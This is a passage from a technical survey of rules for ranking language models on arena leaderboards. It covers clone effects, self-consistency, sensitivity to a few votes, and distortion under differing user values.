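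The cycle above, in which A beats B by 12 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 6 and C beats A by 13 to 7, shows how Kemeny's rule fails when a clone is added. Its original ranking is B, C, A, which overrides only A's win over B. If a copy of B joins the list and splits 10 to 10 with the original, keeping both copies ahead of C and A means overriding two wins for A. Overriding C's win over A now contradicts fewer judgments, so A comes first, followed by the two copies of B and then C. Under ranked pairs, both copies of B stay ahead of C and A, because the method still skips A's wins over them.

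### How copies of one model distort predictions about others

Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which clones affect Elo's predictions. A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B on the list, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63 per cent of the time. (An exact Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data gives 62 per cent.)

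This happens because the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its observed wins. With one copy of B, A's near-even record against B and its lopsided record against C count equally towards its total. The fit predicts that A beats C 78 per cent of the time, which is already too low because the three win rates do not follow the product rule. With ten copies, A's total comes from ten near-even records and one lopsided one. To match that total, the fit puts A only slightly above the copies of B and, by the same reasoning, C only slightly below them.

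As more copies are added, the prediction approaches the figure that the product rule gives for a chain through B, which is odds of 55/45 × 52/48 = 1.32, or 57 per cent. The direct votes between A and C then have almost no influence, although none of them has changed.

### Clone effects from judges who differ

If every vote followed one Bradley–Terry model and votes were unlimited, copies would have no effect, because the fit would recover the same strengths from any list. Copies can therefore affect the ranking only if the votes do not fit the Bradley–Terry model or there are too few of them. A common reason for a poor fit is that judges have different tastes.

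The 20 judges in the running example each have a consistent ranking, but their rankings differ. B leads A by 27 wins to 22. Suppose A's developer enters seven copies of A, and the copies split evenly against each other. Each copy then has 11 wins over B, 11 over C and 60 over the other copies, for a total of 82. B has 63 wins over the copies and 18 over C, for a total of 81, so all seven copies now rank above B. This happens because A beats B in their direct comparison, which the copies repeat seven times, while B's large win over C still counts only once.

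Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the same problem for reward models, where the options are answers and near-copies are common. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two answers nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard method, fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense, even when the data contain the exact win rate for every pair.

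Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. For example, if the space is a square and the data contain answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) changes the weights of the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, for a total of 0.42, which is little more than the third answer had alone. The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted average of their win rates, and they prove that it is robust if each judge's rewards change gradually across the space. In the running example, giving the seven copies of A the combined weight of one model would put B back in first place.

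Procaccia and colleagues also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies. This is one synthetic case, and they draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in real data. The weighted fit requires a measure of distance between answers. A leaderboard operator would need a measure of distance between models, and a developer could try to disguise a copy.

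### Clone effects from sampling noise

Hays and colleagues show that copies of a model can help its developer even if all judges share the same preferences and Bradley–Terry describes them perfectly. Each copy receives its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and a developer who cares about its best-placed model gets another chance at a lucky score. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If two copies have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value. For an Arena score with an interval of ±6 points, that is a gain of about 1.7 points, which can be enough to move up a place near the top of the leaderboard.

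A copy also competes with every other model, which can help or harm its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this "new competitor" effect becomes small as votes accumulate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, another copy always helps if the model has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to. For example, if ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent.

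To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as true. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger for models with many close rivals and on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts. Arena's top models were closely matched when the study was done, with the first beating the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time. Unlike the private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, adding copies does not require hiding results, because every copy appears on the public board.

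### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and the operator fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual. The operator then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, which score 1052 and 1069 by chance. If the developer ranked the 1052 copy first, both end up with 1052. If it ranked the 1069 copy first, the scores stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best score is the score its first-ranked copy received, so the second copy provides no extra chance at a high score. The operator needs to know which models belong to the same developer, but not which models are copies.

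The guarantee is approximate. With enough models, a developer that enters anything other than one copy of each distinct model can raise its expected payoff by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. The payoff is the total value the developer places on the leaderboards where it comes first, such as the overall board or the board for open-weight models. If developers rank their own models correctly, the adjustment also never increases the largest error in the scores.

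Developers may not know the correct ranking, or may have a reason to misreport it. For example, a developer's closed model might be slightly better than its open one, but only the open model has a chance of winning its leaderboard. If the developer ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model could lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting scores separately within each leaderboard. Another version applies the developer's ranking only where confidence intervals overlap, so that enough data can override a mistaken ranking.

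This mechanism deals only with chance. In the running example, seven copies of A would still finish above B, whatever order the developer ranked them in. The weighting by Procaccia and colleagues would reduce the copies' combined influence, but each copy would still have its own random error. An operator worried about both problems would need both corrections.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) addresses redundancy with a method called Nash averaging. The method uses the same two-player game as a maximal lottery, but the payoffs are log-odds of winning instead of margins. If several probability distributions solve the game, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A model's score is its average log-odds of winning against a model drawn from that distribution.

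In one published example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time, so all three models have the same average. If a copy of C joins the list, B has two opponents that it nearly always beats and A has two that it nearly always loses to, so a simple average puts B first and A last. Nash averaging gives A and B a probability of one third each and splits the remaining third between C and its copy, so all four models score zero, as the three did before.

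Balduzzi and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks. One player chooses a model and the other chooses a task on which that model does badly, so the solution also assigns a weight to each task. If the data contain a second copy of a task, the two copies split the weight that a single copy would get, so nobody has to decide which tasks are redundant.

### Whether duplicate prompts should count

Both sides in this dispute want copies of models to have no effect, but they disagree about copies of prompts and tasks. The 2023 study by Lanctot and colleagues treats each task as a voter, so two copies of a task count as two votes, while game-theoretic ratings count them as one. Marc Lanctot also co-wrote the two later papers described here that defend the game-theoretic approach, so the division is not between rival groups.

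Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, give two practical reasons for ratings to ignore duplicates. Evaluators can include all their data without checking which prompts test the same skill, and nobody can raise a model's rating on an open site by repeatedly submitting prompts that suit it. Their method treats an arena as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a prompt. It finds a joint distribution of choices from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed choice, and rates each model by how much a player would lose by switching to it. They prove that adding an exact copy of a prompt or a model leaves all existing ratings unchanged.

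*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that Elo gives developers an incentive to specialise. Elo reflects average performance over the prompts that users happen to send, so a developer gains most by improving the skill those prompts test most often. Liu, Gemp and colleagues simulated a series of new models, each designed to achieve the highest rating so far. Under Elo, the models specialised in the skills that were over-represented in the prompts, and adding prompts chosen because they separated the models well increased this specialisation. Under the game-theoretic rating, the models kept a wider range of skills. The simulation assumes that skills are independent and that developers pursue only the rating, so it shows the direction in which each rating pushes developers but not how strong the effect is in practice.

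Lanctot and colleagues reply that if copies of a task have no effect, an evaluator cannot give an important task more weight by repeating it. They also object that choosing tasks adversarially discards most of the data. On scores for eight agents in 54 Atari games, Nash averaging put all the weight on four games and left four agents tied for first. When they added a human player and a random agent, it again used four games, only one of them from the first four. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks, it used two. Most of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, noting that their method "removes control from the user" and may choose weights that the user has good reason to reject.

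Suppose model A gives the better answer to 99 copies of one prompt, and model B gives the better answer to one different prompt. A wins the vote 99 to 1, but Nash averaging gives each of the two distinct prompts half the weight, so the models tie. The tie is sensible if one person sent all 99 copies to promote A. But if 99 people needed help with the same thing, Nash averaging gives their combined needs no more weight than the other person's, and a developer choosing one model for all 100 people would do better with A.

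An operator can't tell from a prompt's text which of these happened, but may be able to tell from the record of who sent it. As far as it can tell judges apart, the operator can limit how often one judge's repeated prompts count and still count the same request from different judges. Arena filters out heavily repeated prompts regardless of who sent them, so it may remove prompts that reflect common needs along with attempts at manipulation.

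## Unequal opponents and sparse comparisons

Total wins are a fair basis for a ranking on a balanced tally, where every model faces the same opponents equally often, but arena tallies are never balanced. Self-consistency, an axiom for unbalanced tallies, requires a model to rank above another if it has equal results against stronger opponents or better results against equally strong ones. Bradley–Terry satisfies this axiom whenever its scores exist, but the win-rate rule violates it. The drawback of self-consistency is that votes between two other models can change the order of A and B. When votes are scarce, a few of them can decide first place.

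### Why arena tallies are unbalanced

Models join and leave an arena at different times, so voters can never directly compare a model that retired in 2024 with one that joined in 2026. Even among models on the site at the same time, some pairs appear more often than others because the operator chooses which pairs to show. For Chatbot Arena, LMSYS designed a sampling rule that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. It tested the rule on votes simulated from Bradley–Terry scores, which it had fitted to 213,576 real votes.

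Arena's original design weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair. If every pair can appear, the weighted tally counts all pairs equally on average, so with enough votes the fit ranks models by average win rate. But weighting can't make up for a pair that could never appear, and it makes each vote on a rare pair very influential.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) simulates a site that shows the two strongest-looking models nine times in ten and otherwise picks a pair at random. With four models, the top pair then appears 91.7 per cent of the time and each of the other five pairs 1.7 per cent, so a vote on one of those five counts 55 times as much as a vote on the top pair. The paper found that, when sampling is uneven, some nominal 90 per cent confidence intervals contain the true difference less than 90 per cent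 of the time.

### How weak opponents raise a win rate

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model that wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with a strong rival and 80 per cent with a weak one. The first copy meets the strong rival 80 times and the weak one 20 times, and wins 32 + 16 = 48 of its 100 comparisons. The second meets the strong rival 20 times and the weak one 80 times, and wins 8 + 64 = 72. Their raw win rates differ by 24 percentage points only because they met the two rivals in different proportions.

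The win-rate rule averages over opponents instead of votes, so it scores both copies at 60 per cent. But if one copy has met only the strong rival and the other only the weak one, the rule scores them at 40 and 80 per cent. Bradley–Terry gives the copies equal scores in the first case, and also in the second if the strong rival beats the weak one with odds of 6 to 1, the odds that the product rule implies.

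In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, Csató (2018) mentions Swiss-system chess tournaments as a practical case. In these tournaments, not everyone plays everyone else, and players with weaker opponents can reach the same number of points more easily.

### Self-consistency

To apply the axiom to models A and B, match each of A's comparisons with one of B's. This is possible only if they have equally many. If A did at least as well in every matched comparison, against an opponent that ranks at least as high, A must rank at least as high as B. If any of A's results was better, or any of its opponents ranks higher, A must rank strictly above B. The opponents' places come from the same ranking, which explains the axiom's name. (Csató's formal version also splits the votes into rounds and matches comparisons within each round.)

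Csató illustrates the axiom with four models. In a version with 20 votes per compared pair, A beats B and C by 15 to 5 each, and B and C each beat D by the same score. A is never compared with D, nor B with C, but self-consistency still determines the whole ranking.

1. B and C have the same results against the same opponents, so they tie.
2. A and D have both met B and C, and A did better, so A ranks above D.
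3. Suppose A ranked no higher than B. A beat B, while B lost to A, so A has the better result there, against an opponent at least as high. A's win over C matches B's win over D, and C ranks above D because it ties with B. A must therefore rank above B after all.
4. The same reasoning puts B and C above D.

Bradley–Terry agrees, with scores of 1.10 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.10 for D.

Kemeny's rule violates a slightly stronger version of the axiom. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization*, give an example with three votes, in which A beats C, B beats D, and C beats D. Kemeny's rule returns three rankings as equally good because they contradict none of the votes: A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and A, C, B, D. But A beat a stronger opponent than B did, which excludes the second ranking. The stronger version also counts extra losses against a model, which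 excludes the third, because B and C both beat D but C also lost to A.

### Why Bradley–Terry is self-consistent

The proof uses the first section's condition that each model's observed wins equal its expected wins. Suppose A meets the axiom's conditions for ranking at least as high as B, but the fit gives A a lower strength than B.

1. A did at least as well in every matched comparison, so it has at least as many wins as B.
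2. A is weaker according to the fit, and its opponents are at least as strong, so its fitted chance of winning is lower in every matched comparison. A therefore has fewer expected wins than B.
3. Observed and expected wins are equal for both models, so A has fewer wins than B. This contradicts step 1.

A's strength must therefore be at least as high as B's. If A also had a better result somewhere and their strengths were equal, A would have more wins than B but no more expected wins. If A had a stronger opponent somewhere and their strengths were equal, A would have fewer expected wins than B but no fewer actual wins. Both are impossible, so A's strength must be strictly higher.

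The proof holds even if judges do not behave as the Bradley–Terry model describes, but it assumes that every vote has the same weight. A fit with unequal weights can therefore violate the axiom on the original votes.

### When the scores exist

In the graph of comparisons, an arrow runs from each model to every model it has beaten at least once. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the scores exist if and only if each group of models connected by comparisons is "strongly connected", meaning that arrows lead from any model in the group to any other. The scores are unique, up to a shared constant, only if all the models form a single group.

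The condition can fail in two ways. In Csató's original example, each pair that meets does so only once, with a clear winner. No arrow leads back to A, so A has no finite score. The condition also fails when the models split into two groups and no model in one group has been compared with any model in the other. Each group can have its own scores, but nothing determines the gap between the two groups' scores.

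Two models in a connected group may never have been compared directly. As Singh and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry relies on transitivity to compare them through other models. A small penalty on large scores, as described earlier for reward models, keeps the scores finite for every tally. The penalty also preserves self-consistency. It adds a term to each model's expected wins, and this term is lower for weaker models, so step 2 still holds.

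### Votes between other models

Independence of irrelevant matches requires that votes between models C and D never affect the order of models A and B. It is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which also excludes votes between A and a third model when ranking A against B. Ranking by total wins satisfies the weaker axiom, because votes between C and D don't change the totals of A and B. Csató proves that no rule satisfies both independence of irrelevant matches and self-consistency when there are four or more models.

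Suppose four models are compared in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, 20 times each. Each of these pairs splits 10 to 10, except that D beats C 15 to 5.

1. A and C have both met B and D. A did better against D, so A ranks above C.
2. D and B have both met A and C. D did better against C, so D ranks above B.
3. Suppose B ranked at least as high as A. The order would then be D, B, A, C, possibly with B and A tied. A broke even with B and D, while B broke even with the lower-ranked A and C, so A must rank above B. This is a contradiction, so A ranks above B.

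Suppose C beats D by 15 to 5 instead. The new tally is the mirror image of the old one, so B must rank above A. Changing ten votes between C and D has reversed the order of A and B, even though their own results are unchanged. Bradley–Terry puts A ahead by 0.26 in the first case and B ahead by the same margin in the second.

Comparing every pair of models equally often prevents the conflict. Giving each model the same number of votes is not enough, since every model in the ring has 40 comparisons. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, a result that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. The win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry therefore satisfy both axioms on balanced tallies.

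On real tallies, an evaluator has to give up either self-consistency or independence of irrelevant matches. Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute and quotes González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), who in *Paired comparisons analysis* call independence "a property one would rather not have" when players have different opponents. Their view is convincing for a leaderboard. In the ring, the votes between C and D are the only evidence about whether A or B had the harder schedule. The drawback is that someone who recognises C and D can help A by voting for D.

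Part of the axiom can still hold. Csató shows that under some self-consistent rules, if the models in a group have all met each outside model equally often, their order doesn't depend on votes between outside models. The same is true of Bradley–Terry for any two such models. If A and B have met every third model equally often, the stronger one has more expected wins against each, so the fit must rank the model with more total wins higher. Therefore, if two models join an arena on the same day and get the same schedule, their order depends only on their own votes.

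### Pooling votes from different periods

Order preservation is a version of reinforcement for a single pair of models, restricted to tallies in which all models have the same number of comparisons. If a ranking method puts A and B in the same order on two such tallies, or ties them on both, it must do the same on the pooled tally. Csató (2018) proves in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* that order preservation is also incompatible with self-consistency.

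| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–10 | – | 10–10 |
| A against C | – | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| A against D | 10–10 | 10–10 | 20–20 |
| B against C | 10–10 | 5–15 | 15–25 |
| B against D | – | 10–10 | 10–10 |
| C against D | 10–10 | – | 10–10 |

In group 1 every pair splits evenly, so self-consistency requires all four models to tie. In group 2, A and B have the same results against the same opponents, so they tie again. Order preservation therefore requires A and B to tie in the pool.

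But suppose A and B do tie there. C must then rank above D, because it did better against A and B. A and B have the same record except that A broke even with D in 20 comparisons, while B broke even with C in 20. B therefore has equal results against a stronger opponent and must rank above A, which contradicts the tie. Bradley–Terry puts B ahead by 0.08.

Neither group alone contains enough information to separate A from B. In group 1 they have different opponents, but nothing shows which opponents are stronger. Group 2 shows that C is stronger than D, but A and B faced C and D equally often. Csató describes such reversals as a version of Simpson's paradox. The pooled ranking was misleading in the earlier example with coding and writing tasks, but here it is based on more information than the ranking in either group.

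For the same reason, an operator should not score each month separately and then combine the scores. Suppose A beats D in one month, and in the next A draws with B and C draws with D. B and C are in identical positions within each month, so a neutral monthly score cannot distinguish them. But the combined results show that B drew with a stronger model than C did.

### Which rule to use on an unbalanced tally

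González-Díaz and colleagues compared ranking methods on a list of axioms for tournaments with unequal schedules. They found that Bradley–Terry was among the best, and that a less known method called generalised row sum also did well. They also studied two others:

- **Least squares** gives each model the average score of its opponents plus its own average margin per comparison. Generalised row sum is a compromise between this and total margin.
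- **Fair bets** adds up the scores of the models that a model has beaten, once for each win, and divides by its number of losses. *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), an earlier version of the study, found that it fails some arguably important axioms.

The table shows how four rules fare on the axioms in this section.

| Rule | Self-consistency | Independence of irrelevant matches | Order preservation |
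|---|---|---|---|
| Total wins minus losses | no | yes | yes |
| Generalised row sum | yes | no | no |
| Least squares | yes | no | no |
| Bradley–Terry | yes, if scores exist | no | no |

These axioms do not separate the last three rules, but there is another reason to prefer Bradley–Terry to least squares. Extra wins can lower a model relative to another under least squares, but never under Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B by 95 to 5, and B beats C by 95 to 5. Least squares puts A 0.9 above B and 1.8 above C. If A then wins 100 new comparisons with C, its average margin against C is 1, which is less than 1.8, so the fit moves A closer to both models and its lead over B falls to 0.63.

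### How few votes can change the leader

A self-consistent ranking can still rest on too few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

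Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, Huang and colleagues calculated how the gap between two models' scores would change if any one vote had slightly less weight. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effects and fitted the scores again. They confirmed every reversal they report with this second fit, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking.

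Upsets have large effects because a model's expected wins must equal its actual wins. Removing a loss leaves the model's actual wins unchanged but lowers its expected wins by the chance it had of winning that comparison, so its score has to rise to make up the difference. That chance might be 0.95 against a weak model but only 0.5 against an equal.

The effect is still small in absolute terms. For a model with 3,000 votes and about a 70 per cent chance of winning each, removing two such upsets raises the score by roughly half an Elo point, while the score's 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 14 points either way. A lead that two votes can reverse is therefore practically a tie, and a reader could also see this from the intervals.

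MT-bench, which has expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much less sensitive. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 in first place. They suggest that the expert judges and the question design explain the difference. But MT-bench also has more votes per pair of models, about 224 for its six models compared with about 29 for the 64 models in the Arena data. They also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores, so a clearer leader could explain much of the difference.

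Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test and also tried reversing votes.

| Data | Votes | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
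| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two studies differ by a factor of ten on WebDev Arena, so these counts are better read as upper limits than as exact measures of fragility.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval must end up above the other's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd in the Chatbot Arena data, it took 19 removals instead of 2. These figures assume that someone picks the votes deliberately. When the researchers made 30 changes at random, the overall ranking barely moved.

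Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data and its 6.2 per cent of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, some by as many as ten places. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others, because much of the evidence about models that are seldom compared directly comes from their results against shared opponents.

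### Getting more from each vote

When votes are sparse, an operator can learn more by choosing carefully which models to compare. Oyarhoseini and colleagues estimated that adding 25 well-chosen votes to the Chatbot Arena data would reduce a measure of total uncertainty by about 1 per cent. Votes added at random slightly increased it.

In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) go further and compare only the pairs that a sorting algorithm selects. For each pair, they collect votes until one model is the clear winner. The test works like a series of bets that A is better than B. The stake starts at 1, grows with votes for A and shrinks with votes for B. If A is worse, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check after every vote and declare A the winner once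 the stake reaches 20, without raising the risk of error above 5 per cent.

The method allows a higher risk of error on pairs that would take many votes to settle or on which a mistake would matter little. It also favours prompts on which an AI model predicts a clear human preference, and reweights the evidence so that the result still applies to the original mix of prompts.

The table compares the quicksort version with Bradley–Terry on all the votes. Agreement is the share of votes that favour the higher-ranked model, averaged over all pairs. A random ranking scores 50 per cent.

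| Data | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Bradley–Terry, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On the LMArena data, the method saves nine tenths of the votes and loses about an eighth of Bradley–Terry's advantage over a random ranking.

The statistical guarantee is only that, with high probability, the sorting algorithm will produce the same ranking as it would if it were given the true winner of every pair. When majorities cycle, as many did in these data, that ranking can depend on which pairs the algorithm compares. An operator could instead fit Bradley–Terry to the collected votes, but the recorded win shares would tend to exaggerate the differences between models because voting on each pair stops once one model is far enough ahead.

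## Disagreement as error and disagreement as difference of values

When 11 judges prefer model A and 9 prefer model B, the split can be interpreted as error or as a difference of values. If it is error, one model is better and some judges are mistaken, so a good evaluation rule estimates quality accurately. If it is a difference of values, the judges want different things and no single quality exists, so a good rule treats them fairly. Some axioms are persuasive under only one of these interpretations. The values interpretation also suggests axioms that protect large minorities. The best known of these for leaderboards is local stability, which no rule that works only from a tally can satisfy.

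### Two readings of a judgment

Treating disagreement as error goes back to Condorcet. As Noothigattu and colleagues explain, he regarded each vote as a noisy estimate of a true ranking, and wanted a voting rule to return the ranking most likely to be true. Fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood takes the same approach. Ge and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't suit AI alignment, where people can legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ. They think axioms are a better guide in such cases.

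A tally can't show whether judges disagree because of error or because their values differ. If 60 per cent of judgments favour A, perhaps every judge picks A 60 per cent of the time, or perhaps 60 per cent of judges always pick A. Asking the same judges again would help to distinguish these cases. A judge would repeat the earlier verdict 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the first case and every time in the second.

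Real judgments probably contain both error and disagreement. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project that handled them separately. Stakeholders in a food rescue charity compared organisations that might receive a donation. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers to smooth out errors, then combined the fitted preferences with the Borda count. This method needs many comparisons from each person, which arenas rarely have. Fitting one model to everybody's votes is more practical, but it assumes that a single set of strengths can describe the whole group, an assumption Noothigattu and colleagues call a "leap of faith".

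### How each reading changes the axioms

Anonymity is harder to justify when disagreement is treated as error, because more reliable judges deserve more weight. Suppose one judge picks the better model 90 per cent of the time and three others do so 60 per cent of the time, all independently. If the reliable judge prefers A and the other three prefer B, the first judgment gives odds of 9 to 1 for A and the other three together give odds of about 3.4 to 1 for B, so A is probably the better model. When disagreement is treated as a difference of values, no judge's preference is more correct than another's, so reliability is not a reason to weight them differently.

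Pareto efficiency is persuasive whether disagreement is read as error or as a difference of values. But if all the judges share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, they can be unanimous and still wrong about quality.

If disagreement is error, whether a Condorcet winner should rank first depends on how judges err. If they are equally likely to err on every pair, Kemeny's ranking is the most probable one, and it puts the Condorcet winner first. If their errors follow Bradley–Terry and every pair is judged equally often, total wins contain all the evidence about the order, so a Condorcet winner with narrow victories can rank second. If disagreement reflects different values, the argument for ranking the Condorcet winner first is that a majority would object to any other choice.

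Self-consistency is more persuasive if disagreement is error, because a win over a strong model is then better evidence of quality than a win over a weak one. If judges instead want different things, a model can be strong with some judges and weak with others. Votes between models C and D may then be weak evidence of what the people who compared A with B prefer.

Disagreement is a reason to protect a minority of judges only if it reflects a difference of values. If 40 per cent of judges rank the models in exactly the wrong order by mistake, promoting their favourite means promoting the worst model.

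### The case for testing accuracy instead

If disagreement among judges is treated as error, one could ignore axioms and choose whichever rule recovers the true ranking most often. A rule may violate an axiom only on tallies that almost never occur, and a rule that satisfies every listed axiom may still be inaccurate. In the study by Daynauth and colleagues, sequential Elo predicted held-out Arena votes better than Bradley–Terry did, even though it violates anonymity.

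Nobody knows the true ranking. Held-out votes test how well a rule predicts votes, so a rule can score well by reproducing a bias that the voters share. A simulation has a true ranking, but only because the researcher has assumed how judges err. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore treat axioms as a safeguard. If a fitted model satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity whether or not its assumptions are true, it is less likely to give absurd results when they are false.

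### Distortion

On the values reading, the rival test is how much benefit users lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user assigns every model a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers model *x* to model *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))).

The larger β is, the more often a user picks the better of two models. With β = 5, a user picks the better model 99.3 per cent of the time if the models' utilities are 1 and 0, and 62 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1. The distortion of a rule is the average utility of the best model divided by the average utility of the model the rule picks, with unlimited votes and in the population where this ratio is highest.

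Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of users value model A at 1 and all other models at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other model at 0.1. Almost exactly half the votes on every pair go to each side, although A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. A slightly smaller minority makes the split exact, and a rule that sees one vote per user then has no way to identify A. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one vote per user and enough models, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

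(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 for β = 5.

Maximal lotteries achieve this figure, and the proof is short. For β = 5, the share of votes that *x* wins against *y* is at most

1/2 + 1.25 × U(x) − 0.493 × U(y),

where U is average utility. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best model. So 1.25 times the lottery's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best model's, and the ratio between them is at most 2.53. The same argument works for a Condorcet winner, which also wins at least half its comparisons with the best model. On these assumptions, distortion supports Condorcet-consistency.

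The proof for the Borda count needs two such steps, so the guarantee is the square of the earlier figure, or 6.4. Gölz and colleagues also show that for large β the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of maximal lotteries. They apply this result to Chatbot Arena, whose top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

Bradley–Terry can do worse when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose β = 5 and 97 per cent of users value answer X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while 3 per cent value Y at 1 and the others at 0. X beats Y in 71 per cent of their comparisons, but Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (3.6 per cent against 3.2 per cent). If X and Y are each compared with Z more than about 109 times as often as with each other, Bradley–Terry ranks Y above X, although X's average utility is 0.194 and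 Y's is 0.03. This ranking does no harm if a developer can train a language model to give answer Z, but RLHF usually limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. If the original model almost never produces Z, training will favour Y over X.

For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the loss has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. However, their result applies to an unweighted fit, and Arena reweights votes to offset unequal sampling.

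### Replies to the case for distortion

Distortion requires utilities that are comparable between people. In the example with model A, the conclusion that A is best depends on one user's gain of 1 being worth ten times another's gain of 0.1, a comparison that the votes don't record.

How well each rule performs also depends on how people choose. If users always pick the option they prefer, however slight the preference, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, and plurality is the best rule that selects a single winner. Gölz and colleagues consider these recommendations unnatural, which is one reason they assume random choice instead.

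Distortion, like an axiom, concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how a rule performs on typical votes. It is also based only on average utility, which can be highest for a model that is useless to a large minority.

### What a pooled tally hides

The two six-model populations in the first section show how such a minority can be invisible in a tally. Both populations produce the same tally, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f* in each. But in the divided population, 40 per cent of users have the reverse order and prefer *f* to all of the top three models, while in the mixed population every user's favourite is one of those three.

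The axiom of local stability separates these cases. It comes from the theory of committee elections, and Haghtalab and colleagues extend it to rankings. A ranking is locally stable if there is no *k* for which more than 1/*k* of users prefer one particular model outside the top *k* to every model in the top *k*. For the divided population, the alphabetical ranking fails at *k* = 3, because 40 per cent is more than a third, and at *k* = 4 and *k* = 5, where the limits are 25 and 20 per cent. For the mixed population, it is locally stable.

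The order *a, f, b, c, d, e* is locally stable for both populations, so the example does not prove that they need different rankings. In the divided population, this order puts every user's favourite in the top two. In the mixed population, at most 40 per cent of users prefer any one other model to both *a* and *f*, and at most 20 per cent prefer any one remaining model to all of *a*, *f* and *b*. The order's disadvantage for the mixed population is that only 80 per cent of users would find their favourite in the top three.

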